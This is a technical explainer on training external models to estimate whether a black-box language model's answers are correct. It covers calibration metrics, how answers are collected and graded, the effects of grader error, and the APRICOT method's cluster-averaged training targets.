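# Trained external models that predict whether a black-box language model's answer is correct

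## What an external confidence estimator does and how it is scored

An external confidence estimator is a machine-learning model that predicts whether an answer from a large language model, called the target model, is correct. The estimator takes a question q and the target model's answer a, and outputs an estimate of P(correct | q, a), the probability that the answer is correct given the question and the answer. Developers train the estimator on earlier answers that a grader has marked right or wrong. Users can show the estimate beside an answer, or hold back answers with low estimates and pass them to a person.

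Each answer to a factual question is either right or wrong, so the probability describes a group of answers. If an estimator is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are correct. Two calibrated estimators can still assign very different probabilities to the same answer, because one may use more of the information in the text than the other.

Users have different levels of access to the target model. White-box access includes the model's weights and its hidden states, the vectors of numbers it computes while producing each token. Some companies sell access through an API that returns the text and the probability of each token. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) uses the term "black-box access" in a narrow sense, to mean access to only the generated text. An external estimator can work with this level of access.

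### Why the target model's own confidence falls short

After pre-training, when a language model has only learned to predict text, the probabilities it assigns to its tokens are often a usable measure of confidence. Post-training can make them less reliable. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning on example responses and preference tuning, which trains the model on human or AI judgements of which answers are better. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI (2023) plotted the probability that GPT-4 gave to each lettered option against the share of options that were correct, on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The pre-trained model was highly calibrated, but calibration was significantly worse after post-training. Because the comparison covers one model and the whole of post-training, it doesn't show whether preference tuning in particular was responsible.

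In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. They drew many answers to each question, grouped the ones with the same meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models, which have had no post-training, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned versions were not. Base models also lost calibration when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, so post-training is only one cause of poor calibration.

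Preference tuning can damage a model's calibration, by an amount that depends on the model and on how heavily developers apply the tuning. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions, using the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the confidence in an answer. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.018 in the base version and 0.262 in the tuned one, and the number of wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 rose from 38 to 596. Accuracy also fell, from 55.3% to 45.6%, which explains part of the wider gap but less than half of it. The tuned versions combine supervised fine-tuning with preference tuning, but a separate experiment on Mistral-7B comes closer to isolating preference tuning. It used ten passes of direct preference optimization,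 a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and the gap grew from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the tenth. Ten passes is a stress test, and in Qwen3-8B the same method did not produce the runaway growth in the top token's lead that accompanied the damage in Mistral-7B.

Some of the damage that preference tuning does to calibration can be reversed. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that a preference-tuned model looked very badly calibrated, but that dividing its raw token scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities, which flattens the distribution, largely fixed the problem. The same setting worked on three evaluations. They cautioned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways this adjustment could not fix. The adjustment also requires the token scores, which a black-box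 user does not have. In *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) wrote that most black-box models gave no token probabilities. OpenAI had recently opened access to some, but they warned that providers might withdraw them again for security reasons.

A black-box user can still ask the model how sure it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that this verbalized confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models, but it also cites later evidence of overconfidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters), when simply asked for a percentage, give a number close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

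Larger models have the same problem. ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 frontier models for their confidence on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Several scored worse than random guessing with suitably calibrated confidence, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The questions included high-precision arithmetic and some that nobody could answer, so the result is a poor guide to how often stated confidence fails on ordinary requests. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) suggests two likely causes. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. Instruction-tuned models are also significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from the user.

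### How the estimator differs from its neighbours

LLM judges and reward models also score answers. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to assess an answer without being trained for the task, so its scores are not fitted to the target model's record of right and wrong answers. A reward model is trained on preferences to score how much a rater would like an answer. Raters can like a false answer, and the score need not correspond to a probability. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) note in *Generalized Correctness Models* that, unlike reward models, their multi-target estimator takes the target model's name as an input and learns from that model's past performance.

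A probe is a small classifier that reads the target model's hidden states, so it requires white-box access. Repeated sampling works on a black-box model and requires no graded answers. The user asks the same question several times, measures how similar the answers are and treats agreement as confidence. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking which city had Zeus as its patron god. Two answers name Olympia in different words and one names Corinth, so the three answers have two distinct meanings. More distinct meanings indicate more uncertainty.

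Repeated sampling requires several calls to the target model for every question, and it misses errors that the model repeats. Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers for each near-certain error of the tuned models and found that 68.4% of these errors were rigid, meaning that the same false answer came back. They also tested semantic entropy, which measures how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. Its score for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in tuned ones, where 0.5 is chance. These figures come from an analysis of near-certain errors and may overstate the loss on a normal mix of questions.

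A question-only predictor estimates from the question q alone whether the target model will answer correctly. Lin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, which is a property of a question, from confidence, which is a property of a question and a particular answer. If a model names Thomas Jefferson as the third US president on one run and James Monroe on the next, a question-only predictor has to give both answers the same estimate, while an estimator that also takes the answer as input can rate them differently.

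### Where the method comes from

Blatz and colleagues worked on confidence estimation for machine translation in 2004, well before large language models. The problem is similar, in that a second model estimates how far to trust a machine's translation. Ulmer and colleagues place their estimator, APRICOT, in this line of work. They say its closest relative is a correctness calibrator by Mielke and colleagues (2022), who trained a model on the target's hidden states to predict whether an answer was correct, then fine-tuned the target to express a matching degree of confidence in its wording. Both steps require full access to the target.

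Kadavath and colleagues developed two quantities that recur throughout the field. P(True) is the probability a model gives that an answer is correct when it is shown the answer and asked. It needs no extra training. P(IK), for "I know", is a trained prediction of whether the model can answer a question, made from the question alone. To train it, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, added an extra output to the language model, and fine-tuned the entire model to predict the share of its answers that were correct. On held-out trivia questions, the largest version, with 52 billion parameters, separated the questions it could mostly answer from the rest with an AUROC (explained below) of 0.864. The researchers acknowledged that such a predictor might learn how hard questions are in general rather than what this particular model can answer.

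An assessor is a separate model that predicts how a given system will perform on a given input. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues described assessors in 2022, and Xiao and colleagues class the question-only version of their own estimator as one. Current estimators are also separate models, but they read the system's answer as well as the input.

### Three ways to score an estimator

In a hypothetical example, a target model gives ten answers, six of them correct. Predictor A gives every answer a 0.6 probability of being correct. Predictor B gives 0.8 to five correct answers and one wrong one, and 0.2 to one correct answer and three wrong ones. Predictor C gives 0.99 to all six correct answers and 0.95 to all four wrong ones.

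| Predictor | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence departs from accuracy. The evaluator sorts the N answers into M groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

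$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Predictor A has one group with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, so its error is zero. Predictor B has six answers at 0.8, of which five (0.833) are correct, and four answers at 0.2, of which one (0.25) is correct. Its error is 0.6 × 0.033 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.04. A lower error is better, but the value depends on how the answers are grouped. Ulmer and colleagues use groups of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of predictions. With ten groups of equal width, both of predictor C's scores fall in the same group, between 0.9 and 1, and its error is 0.37. With a separate group for each score, the error would be 0.39.

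AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Six correct and four incorrect answers make 24 pairs. Predictor B scores the correct answer higher in 15 pairs, equal in 8 and lower in 1, so its AUROC is (15 + 4)/24, or about 0.79. Predictor A ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. Although predictor A is perfectly calibrated on these answers, its scores don't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Using its scores to select trustworthy answers would therefore release all ten or none, whereas a cut-off of 0.5 on predictor B's scores releases six answers, five of them correct.

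The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $c_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better here too. If an answer's true chance of being correct is r, predicting p gives an average score of (p − r)² + r(1 − r). This is smallest at p = r, so a forecaster can't improve its average score by exaggerating. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination. Always predicting the overall accuracy of 0.6 gives 0.24, which is predictor A's score. Predictor B's small calibration errors add about 0.002 to that, and the difference in accuracy between its two groups subtracts about 0.082, giving 0.16.

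A Brier score is hard to interpret without the target model's accuracy. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, the target model Gemma3-27B answered 78.8% of MMLU questions correctly. A predictor that gave every answer a 0.788 probability of being correct would score 0.167, almost as good as predictor B, without distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues give a similar warning about their Brier scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, because the model got most of the questions wrong and easy predictions of failure dominate the score. It is safest to compare estimators on the same set of answers.

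Predictor C, the reverse of A, ranks the answers perfectly, but its numbers are useless as probabilities. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case in research mathematics. It examined the probabilities that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave for its success on open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model was highly overconfident on the 87 problems that remained after an audit, but its probabilities still ranked them usefully, with an AUROC of 0.714.

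### Recalibration

A user with some graded answers can correct such a score by recalibration, which fits a curve that maps raw scores to observed accuracy. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped logistic curve by adjusting its slope and position. Isotonic regression fits a step function that can take any shape as long as it never falls as the raw score rises.

An increasing Platt curve keeps the answers in the same order, so it doesn't change AUROC. Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring scores into ties, which may change AUROC slightly. It also overfits more easily because its curve is less constrained in shape. On the ten answers above, it would map C's 0.99 to 1 and C's 0.95 to 0. This fits those answers perfectly, but ten examples are too few to show that the mapping would hold for new questions. Evaluators therefore fit the curve on one set of graded answers and measure the result on another.

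No such curve can help predictor A, because a single raw score maps to a single output. Verbalized confidence has the same limit. If a model reports near-certainty for nine answers in ten, recalibration can lower the reported confidence to the accuracy observed among those answers, but it can barely separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

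## Collecting the target model's answers and grading them

The grader's verdicts on past answers are the estimator's correctness labels. Developers produce them in four steps:

1. Choose questions with known answers.
2. Put each question to the target model, in the form in which people will use it.
3. Grade every answer.
4. Divide the questions into a part for training, a small part for recalibration and a part for testing.

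The need for known answers limits where the method works. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained an estimator on the answers of seven target models, and they note that it suits only tasks a machine can grade. Most training questions therefore come from published benchmarks, even when the estimator will later judge other kinds of request.

### Choosing questions

Strong models make few mistakes on easy benchmarks. At 95% accuracy, 10,000 answers contain only 500 errors, and the estimator has to learn what a wrong answer looks like from those 500. Hayes and colleagues therefore favoured benchmarks on which strong models score between 20% and 80%. They left out MMLU because strong models score above 85% on it. Their training set has 32,419 answers to questions from 20 benchmarks:

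| Target model | Training answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 4,960 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4,956 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4,892 |
| Kimi 3 | 4,697 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4,618 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4,584 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3,712 |

The last three models in the table are weaker than the other four. Their answers supply more errors and help the estimator transfer to unfamiliar models. Nine of the benchmarks contain only text and provide 14,641 answers. The other 11 include images, provide 17,778 answers, and range from olympiad mathematics and chart reading to photographs taken by blind people. The researchers included so many image questions because strong models still often get them wrong.

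On the test set, the target models answered 52% of the questions correctly. Four benchmarks fell outside the intended band. MMMU (87.9%) and HallusionBench (84.7%) were too easy, and the text and image versions of Humanity's Last Exam (17.0% and 19.0%) were too hard. Whether a benchmark fits the band depends on the target models, so one that fits today may be too easy for the next release.

Selecting hard questions also affects the estimator's probabilities. Suppose the target model got 50% of the training questions right, and the estimator gives a certain kind of answer a probability of 0.5 because right and wrong answers of that kind were equally common. If the target model is right 90% of the time in use, and its right and wrong answers otherwise look the same as before, the odds of being right are nine times higher, so the true probability for that kind of answer is 0.9. Recalibrating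 on graded answers from the intended use can correct this.

Xiao and colleagues built 18 sets of graded answers without selecting questions for difficulty. Each set pairs one target model with one benchmark. Eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answered both MMLU and the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, and two more answered only MMLU, to test the estimator on models left out of its training. Each set has about 10,000 training answers, so the estimator trained on eight models' answers to one benchmark had about 80,000 labels, covering only about 10,000 different questions. Many of these models are small enough to make plenty of mistakes on MMLU, but a developer whose target is a current frontier model would get far fewer errors from the same questions.

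### Querying the target model

A change in settings can change which questions a model gets right, even if its overall accuracy barely moves. Xiao and colleagues measured this on MMLU:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Questions whose verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: reasoning switched on | 75.6% | 78.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B: sampling temperature raised from 0 to 0.7 | 72.6% | 71.5% | 8.7% |
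| Llama-3.1-8B: weights compressed from 16 to 4 bits | 65.6% | 64.8% | 20.0% |

After such a change, many of the labels already collected for a question-only predictor are wrong. An estimator that also takes the answer as input is less affected, because its input includes the new answer. Xiao and colleagues report that theirs stayed accurate and well calibrated under settings absent from its training data. Collecting answers with the settings, system prompt and tools that users will have is still safest.

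A model can answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. Free-form responses are harder to grade but more realistic, since users rarely see single-letter answers. Xiao and colleagues let their target models respond freely, which gave MMLU responses averaging 198 tokens and some mathematical ones of more than 1,000. Ulmer and colleagues showed the target model a few example questions and answers before each real question, then left the examples out of the estimator's training data.

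### Comparing graders

| Grader | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or fuzzy matching with a reference answer | Almost none | Exact matching fails right answers in other words; fuzzy matching can pass a wrong answer that looks similar |
| Program check, such as running code or comparing numbers | Little per answer, but someone has to write the check | Fails right answers in an unexpected format; passes wrong ones that the check doesn't cover |
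| LLM judge holding the reference answer | At least one model call per answer | Fails valid answers that the reference omits; inconsistent on partly right answers |
| People following a rubric | A person's time for every answer, often two people's | Disagreement on borderline answers |

Exact matching works well when the answer is a letter or a number. On open questions, it rejects many correct answers, according to earlier research cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). Xiao and colleagues used exact matching for Spider, a benchmark in which the model translates a question into a database query. Two different queries can return the same result, so exact matching can mark a correct query wrong.

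An LLM judge can recognise a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, but its verdicts still depend heavily on that reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* reports that judges without a reference tend to accept too many wrong answers, while judges that rely only on references inherit the references' gaps. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) found that, on riddles with more than one defensible solution, individual judges rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the reference, compared with about 5% of answers that people had labelled simply correct.

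Partly correct answers are hard to grade even with a good reference answer. In *Climate Finance Bench* (2025), a person and several judge models sorted 330 answers into correct, incomplete and incorrect. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with the person on 83.9% of answers when "incomplete" counted as a match for "correct", but on only 68.7% when it did not. Newer judges may do better, but the developer still has to decide whether an incomplete answer counts as correct, because the estimator will learn whatever rule the grader applies.

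Judges also differ in price. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared how well several of them judged whether a text was faithful to its source data. Claude Opus 5 agreed most with human labels, but it was too expensive to run on the full dataset, so the researchers used Kimi K3 as their main judge.

### Checking the grader

Developers usually validate a judge on a few hundred answers that people have also graded. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory, at least two people graded each of 300 answers against the reference, and a third settled any disagreements. The judge, Qwen3-32B, matched their verdict on 92.67% of the answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human annotators on 90–93% of answers, depending on which model had written them.

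Human raters also disagree with each other, though less often than they disagree with a judge model. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two human raters gave the same verdict on 95.7% of 235 answers. The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with one of them on 90.2% and with the other on 86.0%.

A judge can be good enough to score a benchmark and still produce many wrong labels. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, the judge's estimate of how often models gave complete answers differed from the human estimate by an average of 1.44 percentage points, but the judge disagreed with people on about 8% of individual answers. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel in a benchmark score, but not in training, where the estimator learns from each label.

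It also matters whether a judge fails right answers or passes wrong ones. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey that covers LLM judges, recommends reporting a judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it passes) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it fails) instead of a single overall figure. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tested legal question answering, a judge agreed with people on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It passed only 3% of the wrong answers but failed 15% of the right ones, often because an answer was accurate but not specific enough. Other judges are too lenient. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of a policy chatbot, GPT-5.4 gave an average correctness score of 1.44 out of 2, while human raters gave 1.24.

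The two largest training sets for external estimators come with little evidence that their grades match human judgment. Xiao and colleagues gave their judge the correct answers, but their paper doesn't name the judge or report how often it agreed with people. In the acknowledgments, they thank a colleague for helping to validate the judge.

Hayes and colleagues graded 15 of their 20 benchmarks by exact or fuzzy matching and used GPT-5-mini as a judge on the five that needed a rubric. A later audit of 12,972 labels found 18 "grading edge cases" (0.14%), far below the 7–14% disagreement between judges and people in the studies of general question answering above. Matching letters and numbers should produce fewer errors than judging free text, which may explain part of the difference. But the paper doesn't explain how the audit worked or report the five judged benchmarks separately, so 0.14%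 is not a reliable estimate of the judge's error rate. GPT-5-mini was also one of the seven target models, so it graded some of its own answers. The survey's checklist advises against this because judges can favour their own output.

### Labelling refusals

A target model sometimes declines to answer or returns nothing. Hayes and colleagues kept these responses and labelled them incorrect, which teaches the estimator to give "I can't answer that" a score near zero. This is useful if questions with low scores go to a person, since a user who gets a refusal still needs an answer. It is less useful if the score is meant to warn readers of false statements, because a refusal may not contain any.

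Refusals can also make an estimator look better than it is. Suppose an estimator has an AUROC of 0.80 at separating right answers from false ones, and always gives refusals the lowest scores. If a fifth of the responses labelled incorrect are refusals, its AUROC rises to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.84, although it is no better at detecting false answers. An evaluator can check for this by computing AUROC with and without refusals.

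A refusal is sometimes the right answer. For example, VizWiz, one of the 20 benchmarks, includes photographs too poor for anyone to answer the question. Labelling every refusal incorrect may also train an estimator to treat cautious wording as a sign of error. Hayes and colleagues found that their estimator was weakest on the hardest benchmarks, where even correct responses contain hedging, but they didn't test whether the refusal labels contributed to this.

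A grader can instead use a third label, as in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), where the grading prompt offers "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". A developer could then leave unattempted answers out of training and handle them separately. This works only if the grader recognises refusals reliably. A person who checked the study's judge agreed with it in 84% of cases about whether the model had abstained. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge labelled the response an abstention and the person did not, so dropping everything this judge labelled a refusal would also discard some real answers.

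### How grading errors change the estimates

Let a be the share of wrong answers that the grader passes, and b the share of right answers that it fails. Suppose that an answer has a true probability p of being correct. The grader can label it "correct" in two ways. Either the answer is right and the grader passes it, with probability (1 − b)p, or the answer is wrong and the grader passes it anyway, with probability a(1 − p). Together these give

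$$P(\text{label is ``correct''}) = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

An estimator minimises the Brier score by predicting the average label, as the previous section showed for a single forecast. The same holds for cross-entropy, the standard training loss for yes-or-no labels. With enough data, the estimator therefore learns the probability that the grader will pass the answer rather than the probability that the answer is right.

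With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, an answer with a true probability of 0.9 gets a score of 0.865, and one with a true probability of 0.2 gets 0.27. All scores must fall between 0.10 and 0.95. For the judge in *Beyond Case Law*, a was about 0.03 and b was 0.15. An estimator trained on that judge's labels would give 0.77 to an answer with a true probability of 0.9. Its highest possible score would be 0.85, so a developer who released only answers scoring above 0.9 would release none.

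An ordinary test won't reveal the problem if the same grader labelled the test set. The estimator's scores match those labels, so its calibration error looks small, and recalibrating on more of them changes nothing. A sample graded by people provides estimates of a and b. The developer can then convert each score s into a corrected probability:

$$p = \frac{s-a}{1-a-b}$$

The sample has to be large enough to estimate a precisely. If it contains 150 wrong answers and the grader passes 10% of them, the 95% margin of error on a is about ±5 percentage points.

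As long as a and b are the same for all answers and add up to less than 1, these errors do not change the order of the ideal scores, but they lower the measured AUROC. If half of the answers are right, a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, an estimator with a true AUROC of 0.90 will appear to have an AUROC of 0.84. Errors in the training labels also add noise, so the estimator needs more examples to learn the same pattern.

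Real graders make more mistakes on some kinds of answer than on others, which can change how the estimator ranks answers. The judges in *CulturalRiddles* failed about 27% of valid but unexpected answers and 5% of plainly correct ones. If we assume for simplicity that they never pass a wrong answer, an unexpected answer with a 0.9 probability of being correct passes with probability 0.9 × 0.73 = 0.66, while a conventional answer with a 0.75 probability of being correct passes with probability 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.71. The estimator then ranks the conventional answer higher even though it is less likely to be correct, and no recalibration curve based on the score alone can correct the order.

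Adding judges helps only when they make different mistakes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out that averaging can't remove an error the judges share, such as marking correct answers wrong when the reference omits them. Disagreement between judges is still useful for deciding which answers a person should check. In one comparison in *CulturalRiddles*, human graders disagreed about correctness on 27% of the cases where the judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate where the judges agreed.

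### Splitting the data by question

When several target models answer the same question, all of their answers should go into the same data split. Otherwise the estimator may be trained on six models' answers to a question and tested on the seventh's. It could then score well by memorizing which answer was right, or that most models got the question wrong, without learning anything that applies to new questions.

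A random split of individual answers makes this overlap almost certain. If seven models answer every question and 85% of all answers go into training, a test answer avoids the overlap only if the other six answers to its question also land in the test set. The chance of that is 0.15⁶, or about 1 in 88,000. Hayes and colleagues therefore split by question, using 85% of the questions for training and 15% for testing. Xiao and colleagues also used the same test questions for every target model. They trained on 70% of each set, kept 5% for recalibration and tested on the remaining 25%.

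The same reasoning applies to questions that share material. CoQA, one of the two datasets that Ulmer and colleagues used, has a series of questions about each passage. Keeping all the questions about a passage in the same split prevents the estimator from learning about the passage in training and using that knowledge in the test.

### How many labels an estimator needs

A few thousand labels are enough for most of the benefit. Hayes and colleagues report that 2,000 examples gave 91% of the performance they got from the full data, and 5,000 gave 96%. Performance rose fastest up to about 1,000 examples. If these percentages refer to AUROC, they overstate the benefit of the smaller training sets, because random guessing already scores 0.5. The estimator trained on the full data reached 0.896 in that experiment. 91% of that is about 0.82, which is only 80% of the full-data estimator's improvement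 over chance, and 96% is about 0.86, or 91% of the improvement.

Other projects have used more data. Ulmer and colleagues trained on 12,000 questions from each dataset and kept 1,500 each for validation and testing, and Xiao and colleagues had about 10,000 training answers per target model. The number of answers needed also depends on the target model's accuracy. If the model is right half the time on a benchmark, 2,000 answers contain about 1,000 errors, but if it is right 95% of the time, they contain only about 100.

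Errors from another kind of task can make up part of a shortage. Hayes and colleagues trained estimators on small numbers of text examples, with and without their image questions, and measured AUROC on text benchmarks:

| Text examples | Text only | With image questions added |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| 1,000 | 0.730 | 0.789 |
| 2,500 | 0.791 | 0.815 |

Adding the image questions to 1,000 text examples worked about as well as using 2,500 text examples alone. Because the image set is much larger than the text samples, adding it to reduce the number of text examples is worthwhile mainly for a developer who already has such data or can grade it cheaply.

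## Choosing the training target

A correctness label is 1 or 0, but an estimator has to output a probability. The developer therefore chooses a training target, the number that the estimator learns to output for each answer, and a loss, the formula that penalises the estimator for missing it. The target can be the answer's own label or an average of several labels:

| Training target | What the estimator learns to predict | Answers to collect and grade |
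|---|---|---|
| The answer's own label | Whether this answer is correct | One per question |
| The share of correct answers in a cluster of similar questions | Largely how well the target model does on such questions | One per question |
| The share of correct answers when the target model answers the same question repeatedly | How well the target model does on this question | Many per question |

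### Why right-or-wrong labels are enough

An estimator that sees only zeros and ones in training can still learn that an answer has a 70% chance of being correct. Suppose it can't tell 100 answers apart, and 70 of them are correct. It has to give all 100 the same score. The average loss depends on that score as follows:

| Score | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
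| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Cross-entropy charges −log p for a correct answer with score p and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one. If a share r of the answers that look alike to the estimator is correct, the average loss is

$$L(p) = -r\log p - (1-r)\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is −r/p + (1 − r)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = r. Squared error has its minimum at the same point, as the first section showed for the Brier score. But if an answer is more likely right than wrong, expected absolute error keeps falling until the score reaches 1, so an estimator trained with it would output 1 for every such answer.

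Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes more heavily than squared error does. Raising a wrong answer's score from 0.5 to 0.999 multiplies the loss by about ten under cross-entropy, but only by about four under squared error. Grading mistakes can therefore do more damage under cross-entropy, because a high score on a right answer that was labelled wrong is penalised as a confident error.

Both losses also work with targets between 0 and 1. The best score is then the average target among the answers the estimator can't tell apart. If a developer averages labels before training, the estimator learns to predict that average, which may differ from the probability that a particular answer is correct.

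These results assume unlimited data. In a real training set nearly every text is unique, so a large network can memorize the labels and give each training answer a score close to 0 or 1. The training loss is then almost zero, but the scores on new answers are overconfident. Developers limit this by training for only one pass over the data, or by keeping the version of the estimator with the lowest loss on held-out answers.

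### How APRICOT builds its targets

APRICOT uses cluster averages, because Ulmer and colleagues expected finer-grained targets to give better calibration than single labels. They took the idea from the groups used in expected calibration error. A black-box model supplies no reliable confidence to group by, so they grouped answers by the similarity of the questions:

1. Sentence-BERT, a small language model, turns each question into a vector. Questions with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together.
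2. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, finds dense groups of vectors. It needs a minimum cluster size, here 3, but no preset number of clusters.
3. The target for every answer in a cluster is the share of the target model's answers in that cluster that are correct.
4. DeBERTaV3, a language model much smaller than the target models, reads the question and the answer and learns to output the target. The loss is squared error.

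Stephanie Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) earlier used the model's accuracy on each category of mathematical question in a similar way. If a dataset has no categories, clustering takes their place.

The clusters vary in how much their questions have in common. One TriviaQA cluster contains three questions about fluid ounces in an imperial pint, half a pint and a quarter of a pint. Another contains two versions of "In what country was the game of golf invented?", a question about who invented basketball in Massachusetts, and questions about countries where most people love rugby or golf. A model could easily answer the questions about golf's origin correctly and the others incorrectly, yet all the answers would receive the same target. On CoQA, whose questions refer to a passage, one cluster of six contains "Who was killed?" four times. This wording gives little indication of how hard it is to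 find the answer in a particular passage.

Ulmer and colleagues checked the clusters by comparing pairs of questions. On CoQA, the average similarity between question vectors was 0.70 within clusters and 0.00 between unrelated questions. The algorithm forms clusters from such vectors, so a high value is expected. Word overlap is a more independent check, and it was also higher within clusters (0.47 versus 0.08). Neither measure tests whether the target model is similarly accurate on all the questions in a cluster, which the method relies on.

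HDBSCAN also leaves some questions outside every cluster. Ulmer and colleagues mention these questions but don't say in the paper which target they received. Common HDBSCAN software labels them all −1. If the training code treated −1 as another cluster, a large set of unrelated questions shared one target. If the code dropped these questions, the estimator trained on fewer than the 12,000 questions per dataset that the paper reports.

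### APRICOT's results

Ulmer and colleagues tested the method on two target models that are now several generations old, Vicuna v1.5 with 7 billion parameters and GPT-3.5. They compared cluster targets with binary labels and with the percentage that the target model stated when asked for its confidence:

| Target model and dataset | Accuracy | AUROC: cluster | AUROC: binary | AUROC: stated % | ECE: cluster | ECE: binary | ECE: stated % |
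|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, TriviaQA | 58% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Vicuna, CoQA | 44% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 85% | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| GPT-3.5, CoQA | 55% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

Both versions of the estimator ranked answers better than the stated percentages did. Training on cluster targets gave a lower calibration error than training on binary labels in all four comparisons, but it clearly improved the ranking only for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, where each AUROC had a standard error of 0.02. On CoQA the two versions ranked answers equally well.

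GPT-3.5's stated percentages had the lowest calibration error on TriviaQA, but a model with 85% accuracy can get a low error by stating about 85% confidence in nearly every answer. On CoQA, where GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time, its calibration error rose to 0.25.

For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the estimator trained on cluster targets had a Brier score of 0.12, and the one trained on binary labels had a score of 0.14. Always predicting 0.85 would score about 0.13, so the cluster-target estimator was slightly better than a constant prediction and the binary-label estimator was slightly worse.

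Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the weaker results with binary labels, because Ulmer and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and weight decay separately for each combination of target model, dataset and kind of training target. But the models trained on the two kinds of target also differed in their loss function and in how they weighted right and wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the targets.

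### What a cluster average teaches

Every answer in a cluster gets the same target, which is the fraction of the cluster's answers that are correct. If two of three answers are correct, all three get 0.67, including the wrong one. An answer's own label still has some influence, because changing it moves the target by 1/n in a cluster of n answers. That is 0.33 for three answers and 0.02 for 50.

Let r be the probability that an answer is correct, and m the expected accuracy of the other answers in its cluster. The expected target is then

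$$\frac{1}{n}\,r + \frac{n-1}{n}\,m$$

With m = 0.5, the expected target in a cluster of three is 0.67 for an answer that is certainly right and 0.33 for one that is certainly wrong. In a cluster of 50, the values are 0.51 and 0.49. An estimator trained on clusters this large learns mainly how hard the questions are, and almost nothing about the quality of each answer.

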